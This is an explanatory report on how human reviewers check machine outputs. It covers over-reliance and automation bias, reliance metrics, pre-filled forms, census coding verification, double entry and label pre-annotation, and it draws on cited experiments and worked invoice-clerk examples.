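The more accurate a machine is, the stronger the evidence a reviewer needs before overriding it. If missing an error and making a false correction are equally harmful, she should override an answer only when what she sees is at least p/(1 − p) times as likely to occur with a wrong answer as with a right one, where p is the machine's accuracy without review. That ratio is 4 for a machine that is 80 per cent accurate and 19 for one that is 95 per cent accurate. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false correction, the second ratio falls from 19 to 1.9. Telling reviewers to "be more critical" can therefore make results worse even if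 they follow the instruction perfectly.

The same calculation applied to the 60 disagreements gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4. The reason for the low score remains unclear, since a reviewer who never opens the PDF can score the same as one who reads it without understanding it. The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, and they give no value for a reviewer who rejects nothing, because z of zero is infinite.

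### When accepting everything is the best policy

Suppose a reviewer gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right on her own, and she accepts every answer from a machine that is 95 per cent accurate. The answers she approves are then 95 per cent accurate, 15 points better than she would do alone. But because she accepts all of the machine's errors, her over-reliance rate is 100 per cent and her relative self-reliance is zero, and an auditor might conclude from those figures that she has stopped doing her job.

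If her errors are independent of the machine's, they disagree on 230 of every 1,000 questions. The machine is right on 190 of these and she is right on 40. If she knows only that they disagree, her best policy is to accept all the machine's answers, even though choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would give 99 per cent accuracy.

But suppose that she is 99 per cent accurate on clean scans, while the machine is still 95 per cent accurate. When they disagree about a clean scan, she is right about 84 per cent of the time, again assuming independent errors. If she accepts everything, she misses corrections that she could have made. Judging her policy therefore requires knowing both the two average accuracies and whether she can tell from a particular case that she is more likely than the machine to be right.

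What people have been told about the machine matters too. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* discusses an experiment in which workers made estimates about students with help from a statistical model. The experimenters told them that the model was 85 per cent accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure, but its accuracy on the test cases was 66.5 per cent. A worker who accepted a lot of wrong advice may have been reasoning well from false information. This is still over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong outputs, but it is weak evidence of a bias.

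Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, show how far the acceptance rate alone limits what a reviewer can achieve. For yes-or-no questions, with acceptance rate A and a machine that is right more than half the time, the highest possible approved accuracy is

1 − p + A if A is at most p, and 1 + p − A if A is higher

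A reviewer can reach 100 per cent accuracy only if her acceptance rate, A, equals the machine's accuracy, p, and she rejects exactly the wrong outputs. If A is below 2p − 1, she cannot beat the machine. With a 95 per cent machine, that limit is 90 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 120 answers in 1,000 must have rejected at least 70 right ones, because only 50 were wrong, so she has lost more right answers than she could have gained. A reviewer who accepts too much can still beat the machine, even at an acceptance rate of 99 per cent, if her few rejections are correct.

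Schoeffer and colleagues also work out what happens when a reviewer cannot tell right from wrong at all. Her expected accuracy is then

A × p + (1 − A)(1 − p)

which rises steadily as she accepts more. If she goes from accepting 90 per cent of a 95 per cent machine's answers to accepting 95 per cent, her expected accuracy rises from 86 to 90.5 per cent with no improvement in judgement. An explanation feature that raises accuracy in a trial might have done nothing more than this. To find out, the experimenters need to report what happened to right and wrong outputs separately, as well as the overall accuracy.

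### Separating the two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier experiments. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have accepted more of its advice. But when researchers count the individual mistakes, they often find that most losses came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have accepted less.

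The 60 disagreements above show how both can be true. The reviewer accepted wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice 10 times, so over-reliance was the more common mistake. She got 38 answers right, but would have got 40 right by accepting all the advice.

To resolve this, Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. Here it is 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same case, the same advice and the person's own first answer. If that information were enough to identify every error, the ideal level would be 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent, and this reviewer would be following the AI slightly too often. If it gave no clue about which answer was right, the ideal level would be 100 per cent, and she would not be following the AI often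 enough. The same behaviour can therefore be over-reliance or under-reliance in their sense, depending on how well the available information distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose the ideal decision-maker could get all 60 disagreements right. If she had to follow the AI on exactly 42, she would follow all 40 pieces of right advice and two pieces of wrong advice, and get 58 right. The reliance loss is the two answers between 60 and 58, and the discrimination loss is the 20 between 58 and the reviewer's 38. They divide both by the most that combining the two sources could add, which here is 20 answers (60 minus the 40 from always following the AI), giving a reliance loss of 0.1 and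 a discrimination loss of 1.0. Persuading this reviewer to trust the AI a little less would barely improve her accuracy, while helping her see which advice is wrong could improve it a lot.

The method led to a new interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. People with AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not clearly improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

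In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that always following it beat nearly every result Guo and colleagues calculated. Even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so accepting everything was close to the best available policy. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those shown a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, but a similar reliance loss.

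The discrimination loss depends heavily on how well the ideal decision-maker could do, which nobody observes directly. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit that in effect lets her learn from the outcomes of the cases she is judging, so no real reviewer could avoid all of the loss they report. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version. The reliance level alone leaves out the rejection of wrong advice, as Campagner and colleagues object, but the losses do include failures to reject it. A bigger obstacle for a company is that the method needs all four records: first answer, advice, final answer and reference answer.

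### Influence without a right answer

*Influence* is how much a machine's output changes what a person decides. Campagner and colleagues measure it with an *influence index*. They calculate how far the person's final answers agree with the AI's, beyond chance, and subtract the same figure for the answers the person gave before seeing the AI's. They applied the index to four medical experiments in which clinicians answered, saw advice from an AI that was 70 to 80 per cent accurate, and answered again. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the numbers given for the separate experiments add up to 314 clinicians.

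| Task | Clinicians | Final answers matching the AI | Changes to the AI's answer, as a share of all its recommendations | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The last two rows show almost the same agreement, but the AI influenced the X-ray decisions far more than the MRI ones. The radiologists reading knee MRIs mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. The index of zero probably understates the AI's influence on them, since the index was slightly positive in every subgroup that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The X-ray result comes from only seven people reading 12 images each.

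The influence index rises as much when a clinician switches to wrong advice as when she switches to right advice, so a high index is not necessarily good. Campagner and colleagues therefore also calculate a score for appropriate reliance, which takes changes in confidence into account. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who is right and already completely certain cannot become more confident, so her correct diagnosis lowers the score. Experts may often be certain and right, which makes their low scores hard to interpret.

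Some measures require asking people for a first answer, and most of the others require a reference answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured influence without either by randomising the advice. In their trial at the AI company Anthropic, 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The participants did not know about the coin toss.

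On the analytical decisions, the experts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would be expected if the agent had no influence. A coin toss determined the agent's option, so the result can't be explained by the experts and the agent simply thinking alike. An ordinary acceptance rate of 86 per cent could be. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). None of this counts as over-reliance, because both options were defensible and the experts had no wrong output to accept. But it shows that an expert's approval can add little independent judgement even when the approved output is not wrong.

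The participants' own accounts would not have revealed this. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. If a company asks its reviewers how much the software affects their decisions, they may answer sincerely and still greatly underestimate the effect.

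## Why reviewers let machine errors through

The usual argument for human review is that a person checks each output, so she will catch the errors. But before a clerk can correct a wrong invoice field, she has to look at the PDF, recognise that the field doesn't match it, trust her own reading over the software's, and enter the right value. If any of these steps fails, the error goes through. The correction rate is therefore a product of four probabilities, each of which applies only to the errors for which the earlier steps succeeded:

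correction rate = P(looks) × P(recognises the error) × P(trusts her own reading) × P(enters the right value)

Suppose 500 fields are wrong. The clerk opens the PDF for 70 per cent of them (350), sees the mismatch in 80 per cent of those (280), sides with her own reading in 75 per cent of those (210), and types the right value in 95 per cent of those (about 200). She corrects only 40 per cent of the errors, even though no step fails more than 30 per cent of the time. To reach the 80 per cent that Chohlas-Wood assumed for flagged benefit errors, each step would have to succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A flag makes the first step easier by showing her where to look, but she still has to complete the other three.

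These probabilities apply only to wrong outputs. A clerk who opens the PDF 70 per cent of the time overall may open it more often when a field is wrong, if wrong fields tend to look odd. She can also catch some errors without opening the PDF, such as a charge of 1.4 million euros from the stationery supplier.

### Looking at the evidence

Reviewers can miss errors because they check too little of the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by varying how many lines of company accounts an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up while checking drafts that reported revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some drafts contained a *seeded error*, a known mistake put there on purpose. The reviewer caught none of these errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine. The reviewer was the same throughout, so the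 difference came from how much of the evidence it saw. The experiment did not test people, who also get tired and decide for themselves when to stop checking.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether the consistency of an automated system's reliability affects how well people notice its failures. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the switching one.

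The study compared steady with changing automation, so it suggests that people check less when a machine performs consistently, not that better automation makes them careless. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. This result is more encouraging than the vigilance research behind Bainbridge's argument, although half an hour of monitoring is much shorter than a working day. A clerk who reviews outputs while also answering the phone is more like the participants who had to steer while monitoring.

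Research on visual search gives a more direct reason to expect reviewers to miss an accurate machine's rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target that appeared in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of displays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7 per cent of the common targets and 30 per cent of the rare ones, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*. The usual explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and answer "nothing there" after inspecting less of the display.

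People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

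As software improves, its errors become rarer, which could lead reviewers to stop searching before they find one. This is probably most relevant when the reviewer has a lot to search, such as a ten-page contract in which the software got one clause wrong. A clerk comparing one amount with one line of an invoice has much less to search and so little opportunity to stop early.

Even if her attention falls, the company may be better off. Suppose the software's accuracy improves from 95 to 99 per cent, so that it gets 100 fields in 10,000 wrong instead of 500. A clerk who corrected 40 per cent of the errors used to leave 300. If she now corrects none, 100 remain. Ignoring any correct fields she changes by mistake, the upgrade can increase the number of remaining errors only if she used to correct more than 80 per cent of the software's errors.

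*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reached a similar result by simulation. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50 to 90 per cent, simulated clinicians' reliance on it rose by only about 8 percentage points on average. For novices on complex tasks, the error rate still fell from 41 to 9 per cent. The result depends on how steeply reliance rises with accuracy.

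Tests with real people give less clear results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that AI predictions can make people put less effort into fact-checking. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, examines an experiment in which recruiters judged job candidates with either a good AI or a bad one. Those with the bad AI did better, as one would expect if the good AI had made the others lazy. But the difference appeared on a measure based on recruiters' confidence ratings, and it was only just significant after the researcher added control variables. Collins also expects that the good AI alone would have outperformed the recruiters on that measure.

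Reviewers who have relaxed their checking may also fail to notice when the machine gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only 12.5 per cent of 48 participants reported noticing that a diagnostic AI had become less reliable. The share was the same among those who had formed a view before seeing the AI's answer.

### Following an instruction that the gauges contradict

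*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this design in detail. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press the right button. There were 100 events over eight flights. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

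The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were correct 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who followed more wrong instructions tended to agree more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task (r = 0.66). They answered that question after the flights, so the correlation does not show whether the attitude or the behaviour came first.

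These results show errors of both omission and commission, but we can't tell from a button press at which step a student went wrong. A student who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have read it correctly and chosen to follow the aid anyway.

### Recognising the error

Seeing the machine's answer first can make a reviewer misread the source document. *Anchoring* is the influence of a figure seen first on a person's later judgement. A clerk who has just seen 1,540 on the screen may read a blurred 1,450 on the PDF as 1,540, even though she might have read it correctly without the suggestion.

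It is difficult to prove that anchoring changes what people see. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people matched faces with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, their performance fell steeply, and so did their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The AI may have impaired their recognition, but people who saw the right answer and deferred to the AI anyway would show the same fall, because they would repeat its errors on both matching and non-matching pairs.

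A reviewer can also misjudge how much an alert is worth. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that over-reliance is often a form of *base-rate neglect*, which means ignoring how common something was before the new evidence arrived. Suppose software flags 90 per cent of fraudulent invoices and 5 per cent of honest ones, and 1 per cent of invoices are fraudulent. The probability that a flagged invoice is fraudulent is then

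(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15 per cent

A clerk who remembers that the software "catches 90 per cent of fraud" may treat a flag as 90 per cent certain and block an honest supplier. Studying the flag more closely won't help her, because she needs to know how rare fraud is. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose this explanation but have not tested whether it accounts for over-reliance in practice.

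### Trusting one's own judgement

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made errors as easy to recognise as they could. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

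When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics raised the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, the 22 per cent increase in average error that Goulas and colleagues report. When the suggestion was too lenient, there was no significant difference between the colleague and AI labels, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

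The AI label therefore made teachers less willing to correct a harsh mark, but it accounts for a small part of the total error. Teachers left almost half of the three-point mistake in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. Anchoring on the 5 may explain some of that, and so may disagreement about the fair mark, since a teacher might not give two points for every correct part. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show what they would have given without one.

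Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred because harshness made the AI seem competent. Their evidence is mixed. In their statistical analysis, higher perceived ability accounts for most of the effect, but teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether it was harsh or lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already chosen.

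It is also unclear how much the direction of an error matters in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts did a simulated medical task, and their willingness to follow the AI did not appear to depend on whether it gave false alarms or missed cases. The paper suggests that they may not have cared which kind of mistake the AI made. Teachers may care more, because they know what an unfair mark does to a student.

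Experts can also trust the machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also made a different mistake by treating the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If a shadow on the image misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

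### Displayed confidence and fluent wording

Mikhaylova and colleagues cite several experiments in which showing people a model's uncertainty did not change how much they relied on it. People felt less confident when the model expressed less certainty, but they accepted its suggestions just as often. In another experiment they cite, people's confidence in their own decisions rose and fell with the model's. This makes it harder for a reviewer to use her confidence as a check, because she may come to feel sure of a figure such as 1,540 when the software reports high confidence in it.

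A clear, well-organised explanation from a colleague is some evidence that she has thought about the problem. But a language model can write equally well about a right answer and a wrong one, so a reviewer who treats polish as a sign of accuracy will sometimes accept errors.

In the trial at Anthropic by Herdagdelen and colleagues, experts usually chose the option the agent argued for, which suggests that such wording may be persuasive. But the agent argued for its option every time, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of making a recommendation. To separate them, a study would have to show different reviewers the same wrong answer either as a bare statement, with an expression of doubt, or with a confident argument.

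### Bias or a sensible use of effort

It may be reasonable to let some errors through, since a check is worth making only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose an error costs 20 euros, a check costs 50 cents, and a check fixes 80 per cent of the errors it covers. If the software is 95 per cent accurate, a check saves 80 cents on average and is worth making. If the software improves to 99 per cent accuracy, a check saves only 16 cents, less than it costs, so a clerk who then stops checking may be making a sound financial choice.

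The flight experiment gives this objection some support. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Always obeying the aid would have produced about 88. Relying on the aid was therefore better than ignoring it, even though it led to errors that the unaided students almost never made. If the students with the aid had been saving their attention for the joystick, they should have followed the target more accurately, but Skitka found no significant improvement. They also did not find the task easier or report making less effort.

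An experimenter could separate bias from saving effort by keeping the machine the same and varying the consequences of an error. A reviewer who is saving effort should check bank account numbers more carefully than street names, and check everything more if mistakes affect her pay. A biased reviewer would respond less to these differences. The distinction matters for laboratory results because participants usually lose nothing by being wrong. The face-matching paper raises the possibility that this is partly why its participants agreed with the AI.

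Recording whether the reviewer opened the evidence would also help. A reviewer who never opened the PDF may have reasonably judged that checking wasn't worth the effort, but one who opened it, read 1,450 and still approved 1,540 had already done the check and ignored the result. The grading experiment is close to the second case. The checklist was on the page, the teachers had to enter a mark anyway, and accepting the AI's mark saved them very little effort. A teacher could still have had a good reason to defer if she believed that the AI marked more accurately, but the low ability ratings make that less likely.

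Skipping a check can save the clerk effort but lose the company money, because she does the 50 cents' worth of checking while the company pays the 20 euros for a missed error. If her manager counts invoices per hour and never counts errors, approving everything may be rational for her at almost any level of accuracy.

### An experiment without automation bias

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found that people used an AI well even though its answer was on screen from the start. They asked 132 online workers to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, chair and truck. For 192 of the photographs, workers had help from an AI, which showed its confidence in each category in shades of green. Each worker had one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about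 as accurate, and one more accurate.

Accuracy improved with all three AIs. Workers using the weakest AI were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. In all three groups, accuracy came close to what a perfect selector would have achieved.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested for automation bias by comparing the workers' accuracy with what it would have been had they always accepted the AI's answer. This is a lenient test, because a person can accept many wrong answers and still do better than someone who accepts all of them. The results near the ceiling are stronger evidence against automation bias, since people who often gave up right answers to follow wrong advice could not have come so close to it.

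The task made nearly every step of correcting the AI easy. Workers could hardly avoid looking at the photograph they were classifying, and most people can recognise a cat, even a blurred one. They saw the right answer after every photograph, so they could learn how good the AI was, how much weight to give a dark shade of green, and when their own judgement was better. They also had to rate their confidence each time, which may have made them think again. The AI's answer was never already selected, so agreeing with it took the same click as disagreeing, unlike on a pre-filled form.

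## Pre-filled fields, suggested labels and drafts

A clerk opens an invoice form in which the software has already entered 1,540 as the amount. She can accept that figure and every other field by clicking "approve" once. To reject it, she has to open the PDF, find the right line, delete the figure and type another, and some systems then require her to enter a reason.

Pre-filling also makes it harder to detect skipped fields. If the clerk skips a field on a blank form, the box stays empty and the system can refuse to save the record. But a pre-filled field she skips looks the same in the record as one she compared with the invoice, so her manager can't tell from the log how many of the approved fields anyone read.

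On the other hand, pre-filling saves typing, and people make mistakes when they type. Pre-filling makes records more accurate if the software errors a clerk misses are fewer than the typing errors she would have made. Statistical offices faced a similar choice decades ago, when the pre-filled answer came from another clerk rather than from software.

### Dependent and independent verification

When someone writes "brain surgeon" on a census form, a coder looks up the number for that occupation. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to check this work. In *dependent verification*, a second person sees the first coder's code and decides whether to change it. In *independent verification*, one or more other people code the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final code. A clerk who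 approves a pre-filled field is doing dependent verification, with software as the first coder.

Lyberg reports a test of dependent verification on records from the 1965 Swedish census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample, and the code that at least two of them chose served as the reference answer. A person's relationship to the head of the household is easy to code, and in one part of the sample checking reduced the errors on this item from 19 to 9, or by 53 per cent. For the person's industry, which needed a three-digit code, checking reduced errors from 80 to 53, or by only 34 per cent. Checking removed the smallest share of errors on the item with the most errors, industry, where the original coders had got 14.6 per cent of the codes wrong.

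These are net reductions, which subtract any errors the checkers introduced. Lyberg thinks they probably understate how well checking worked, because on a hard case the majority of three skilled coders could be wrong and the checker right. Even so, Statistics Sweden often used a rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes remain after dependent verification.

American studies had similar results. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, describes how the National Center for Health Statistics checked its medical coding. Earlier studies there and at the Census Bureau had found that dependent verifiers accepted as many as 70 per cent of wrong codes in some cases, but almost never changed a right code into a wrong one. Such checking therefore rarely lowers accuracy. It also worked better on items that need no judgement, such as age, sex and place of birth. This suggests that it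 would work better for checking invoice amounts than for deciding which budget a purchase belongs to.

The detection rate also varies with the task. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) found in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that people checking codes missed at least half of the errors, while people checking a list of homes for omissions added 81 per cent of the missing homes.

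Missed errors also weaken any quality check that relies on the same reviewers. Harris works through a plan in which a verifier checks 90 codes from a batch and accepts the batch if she finds seven or fewer errors. Suppose 14 per cent of the codes are wrong. A verifier who notices every error would accept the batch about 5 per cent of the time, while one who misses half of them would accept it 71 per cent of the time.

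Independent verification gives more information because people who haven't seen each other's work rarely agree by accident. Harris reports that, in a study of cause-of-death coding, three independent coders all chose the same code in 90.3 per cent of cases, and that code was right 98.5 per cent of the time. When only two agreed, their code was right slightly less than 80 per cent of the time. The office can therefore use disagreements to identify which cases need an expert.

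The drawback of independent coding is that several people have to do the same work. To save money, the American and Swedish censuses of 1970 used a third coder only when the first two disagreed, and Harris's office moved its medical coding to a two-coder system in 1982. Independent coders can also make the same mistake. Lyberg gives the example of an instruction to change code 111 to 123 if a second diagnosis appears on the record. Two coders who stop reading too early will both enter 111 and outvote a colleague who read to the end. In one series of tests that Lyberg cites, the majority's occupation code was wrong in 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases, which is far better than dependent verification usually achieves.

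Lyberg also concludes that an office's better coders should do the original coding rather than the checking. Suppose one group of coders gets 10 per cent of codes wrong, another gets 20 per cent wrong, and whoever does the checking catches half of the errors. Offices usually make the better group the checkers, which leaves 10 per cent of the final codes wrong. If the better group did the original coding, 5 per cent would be wrong. Managers resisted the idea. The calculation assumes that better coders are no better at checking, which is doubtful. But where the share of errors caught stays near half whoever does the checking, a company gains more from improving the software's first answer than from moving its best clerks into review.

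### Double entry and checking by eye

*Double entry* is independent verification for typed data. Someone types the same records a second time without relying on the first, and the computer highlights every field where the two versions differ.

Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, compared it with two other methods. They gave 38 students a spreadsheet and the paper forms it came from, after planting errors in the spreadsheet. Some students typed everything again, some compared screen and paper by eye, and some watched the screen while another person read the paper aloud. On average, the following number of errors remained in 680 entries:

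| Method | Students | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Checking by eye | 12 | 12.42 |

The groups were small, and only the difference between double entry and checking by eye was statistically clear. The poster gives the number of errors left but not the number planted, so readers cannot calculate a correction rate.

In a larger comparison, *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), 195 students typed 30 data sheets themselves. One group then checked their entries by eye, another entered the data twice, and a third entered the data once with no check. The group that checked by eye had about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry group, and did not do significantly better than the group that didn't check at all. Errors left two-thirds of the students who checked by eye with a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard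 measure of how consistent a questionnaire is.

A person checking by eye has to notice a mismatch herself, whereas with double entry she only has to copy what she sees and the computer finds any mismatch. An error remains if both versions contain the same wrong value, or if she resolves a highlighted difference incorrectly.

In person-first review of invoices, the clerk types the amount before seeing the software's reading. This is double entry, with the software supplying the other entry. Because it requires extra typing, it makes most sense for fields where an error is expensive, such as the bank account number. It would probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. Johnson and colleagues chose which entries to make wrong, so those entries were not necessarily hard to read on paper, whereas real errors can come from smudged scans that both software and clerks misread.

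### When people confirm wrong answers about themselves

Survey interviewers sometimes pre-load an answer too, by reminding people what they said last time and asking whether it has changed. This shortens the interview and prevents false signs of change, which can appear when a person describes the same job differently from one year to the next.

Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, used a processing error in a German survey of households and welfare. Some households had reported that their unemployment benefit had ended. Because of the error, the next year's interviewers told these households that they had reported still receiving it, and asked until when the payments had continued. To correct the mistake, respondents had to contradict the interviewer.

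Official benefit records confirmed that the reminder was wrong for 280 households, and in 64.3 per cent of them the person interviewed did not dispute it. For another 74 households, the records showed that the supposedly mistaken reminder was in fact true, because they had under-reported their benefits the year before. In 92 per cent of these, the person did not dispute it. People therefore distinguished true reminders from false ones to some extent, but most still accepted the false ones.

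People who had rounded a lot of their figures, or whom interviewers rated as uninterested, were no more likely than others to accept the wrong reminder, which suggests that wanting to finish the interview was not the main reason for accepting it. The complexity of their benefit history made more difference. Among people with two or more separate periods of benefit around the earlier interview, 84 per cent accepted the reminder, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Acceptance was also higher where payments had stopped one to three months before that interview (80 per cent) than where they had stopped 14 months or more before it (48 per cent). These people seem to have had trouble recognising the error, so telling them to try harder would probably not have helped much.

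The damage to the survey was smaller than you might expect from the 64 per cent. Of the people who accepted the wrong reminder, 12 per cent also gave a wrong answer about whether they were currently receiving benefit, compared with 1 per cent of those who corrected it.

### Suggested labels for data

*Annotation* means labelling data, often to train or test an AI system. In *pre-annotation*, software suggests labels and people correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers that tested what affects this kind of review.

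Each worker looked at ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker had to mark as correct or incorrect. Scopes are categories of greenhouse gas emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys. The researchers had actually written the statements themselves to control the errors. The reference answers came from earlier expert work on the same tables.

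Beck and colleagues randomly assigned workers to eight groups that differed in three conditions. Some workers had to type the correct value when they marked a suggestion as incorrect, and others did not. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers told half of the workers that the most accurate tenth would get a bonus of 75 pence on top of the £1.95 payment. They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were incorrect and three were correct. They had surveyed some of the workers about their attitudes to AI a week before the experiment.

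| Condition | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker must type the right value | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without this step |
| First three suggestions wrong | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bonus on offer | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Favourable attitude to AI (not randomised) | More | Fewer | Lower |

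The first row confirms that people correct less when correcting takes work. Beck and colleagues emphasise that workers who had to type a value accepted more errors. But these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was two points higher in the simple comparison, and about the same once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra step seems to have made people less likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong.

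This trade-off could be even better in ordinary use, where correct fields would far outnumber wrong ones, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. As another solution, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and a second group enter the corrections, so that nobody saves effort by approving a suggestion.

The bonus did not make the workers check more, which is weak evidence against the idea that they missed errors to save effort. It is weak because the bonus was only 75 pence and nine workers in ten could expect nothing. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. A worker who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57 per cent on the last seven tables, so 66 to 68 per cent is a modest result.

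The kind of error in the suggestion mattered far more than any of the three conditions. Workers caught 82 per cent of the suggestions that misspelt a value, for example by confusing two digits, and about 77 per cent of those that took a real value from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent of those that broke a rule for choosing a value, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table the suggestion was right, but recognising this took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21 per cent of workers judged it correctly. An invoice clerk might likewise notice 1,540 in place of 1,450 but miss a correctly copied amount that should have excluded tax.

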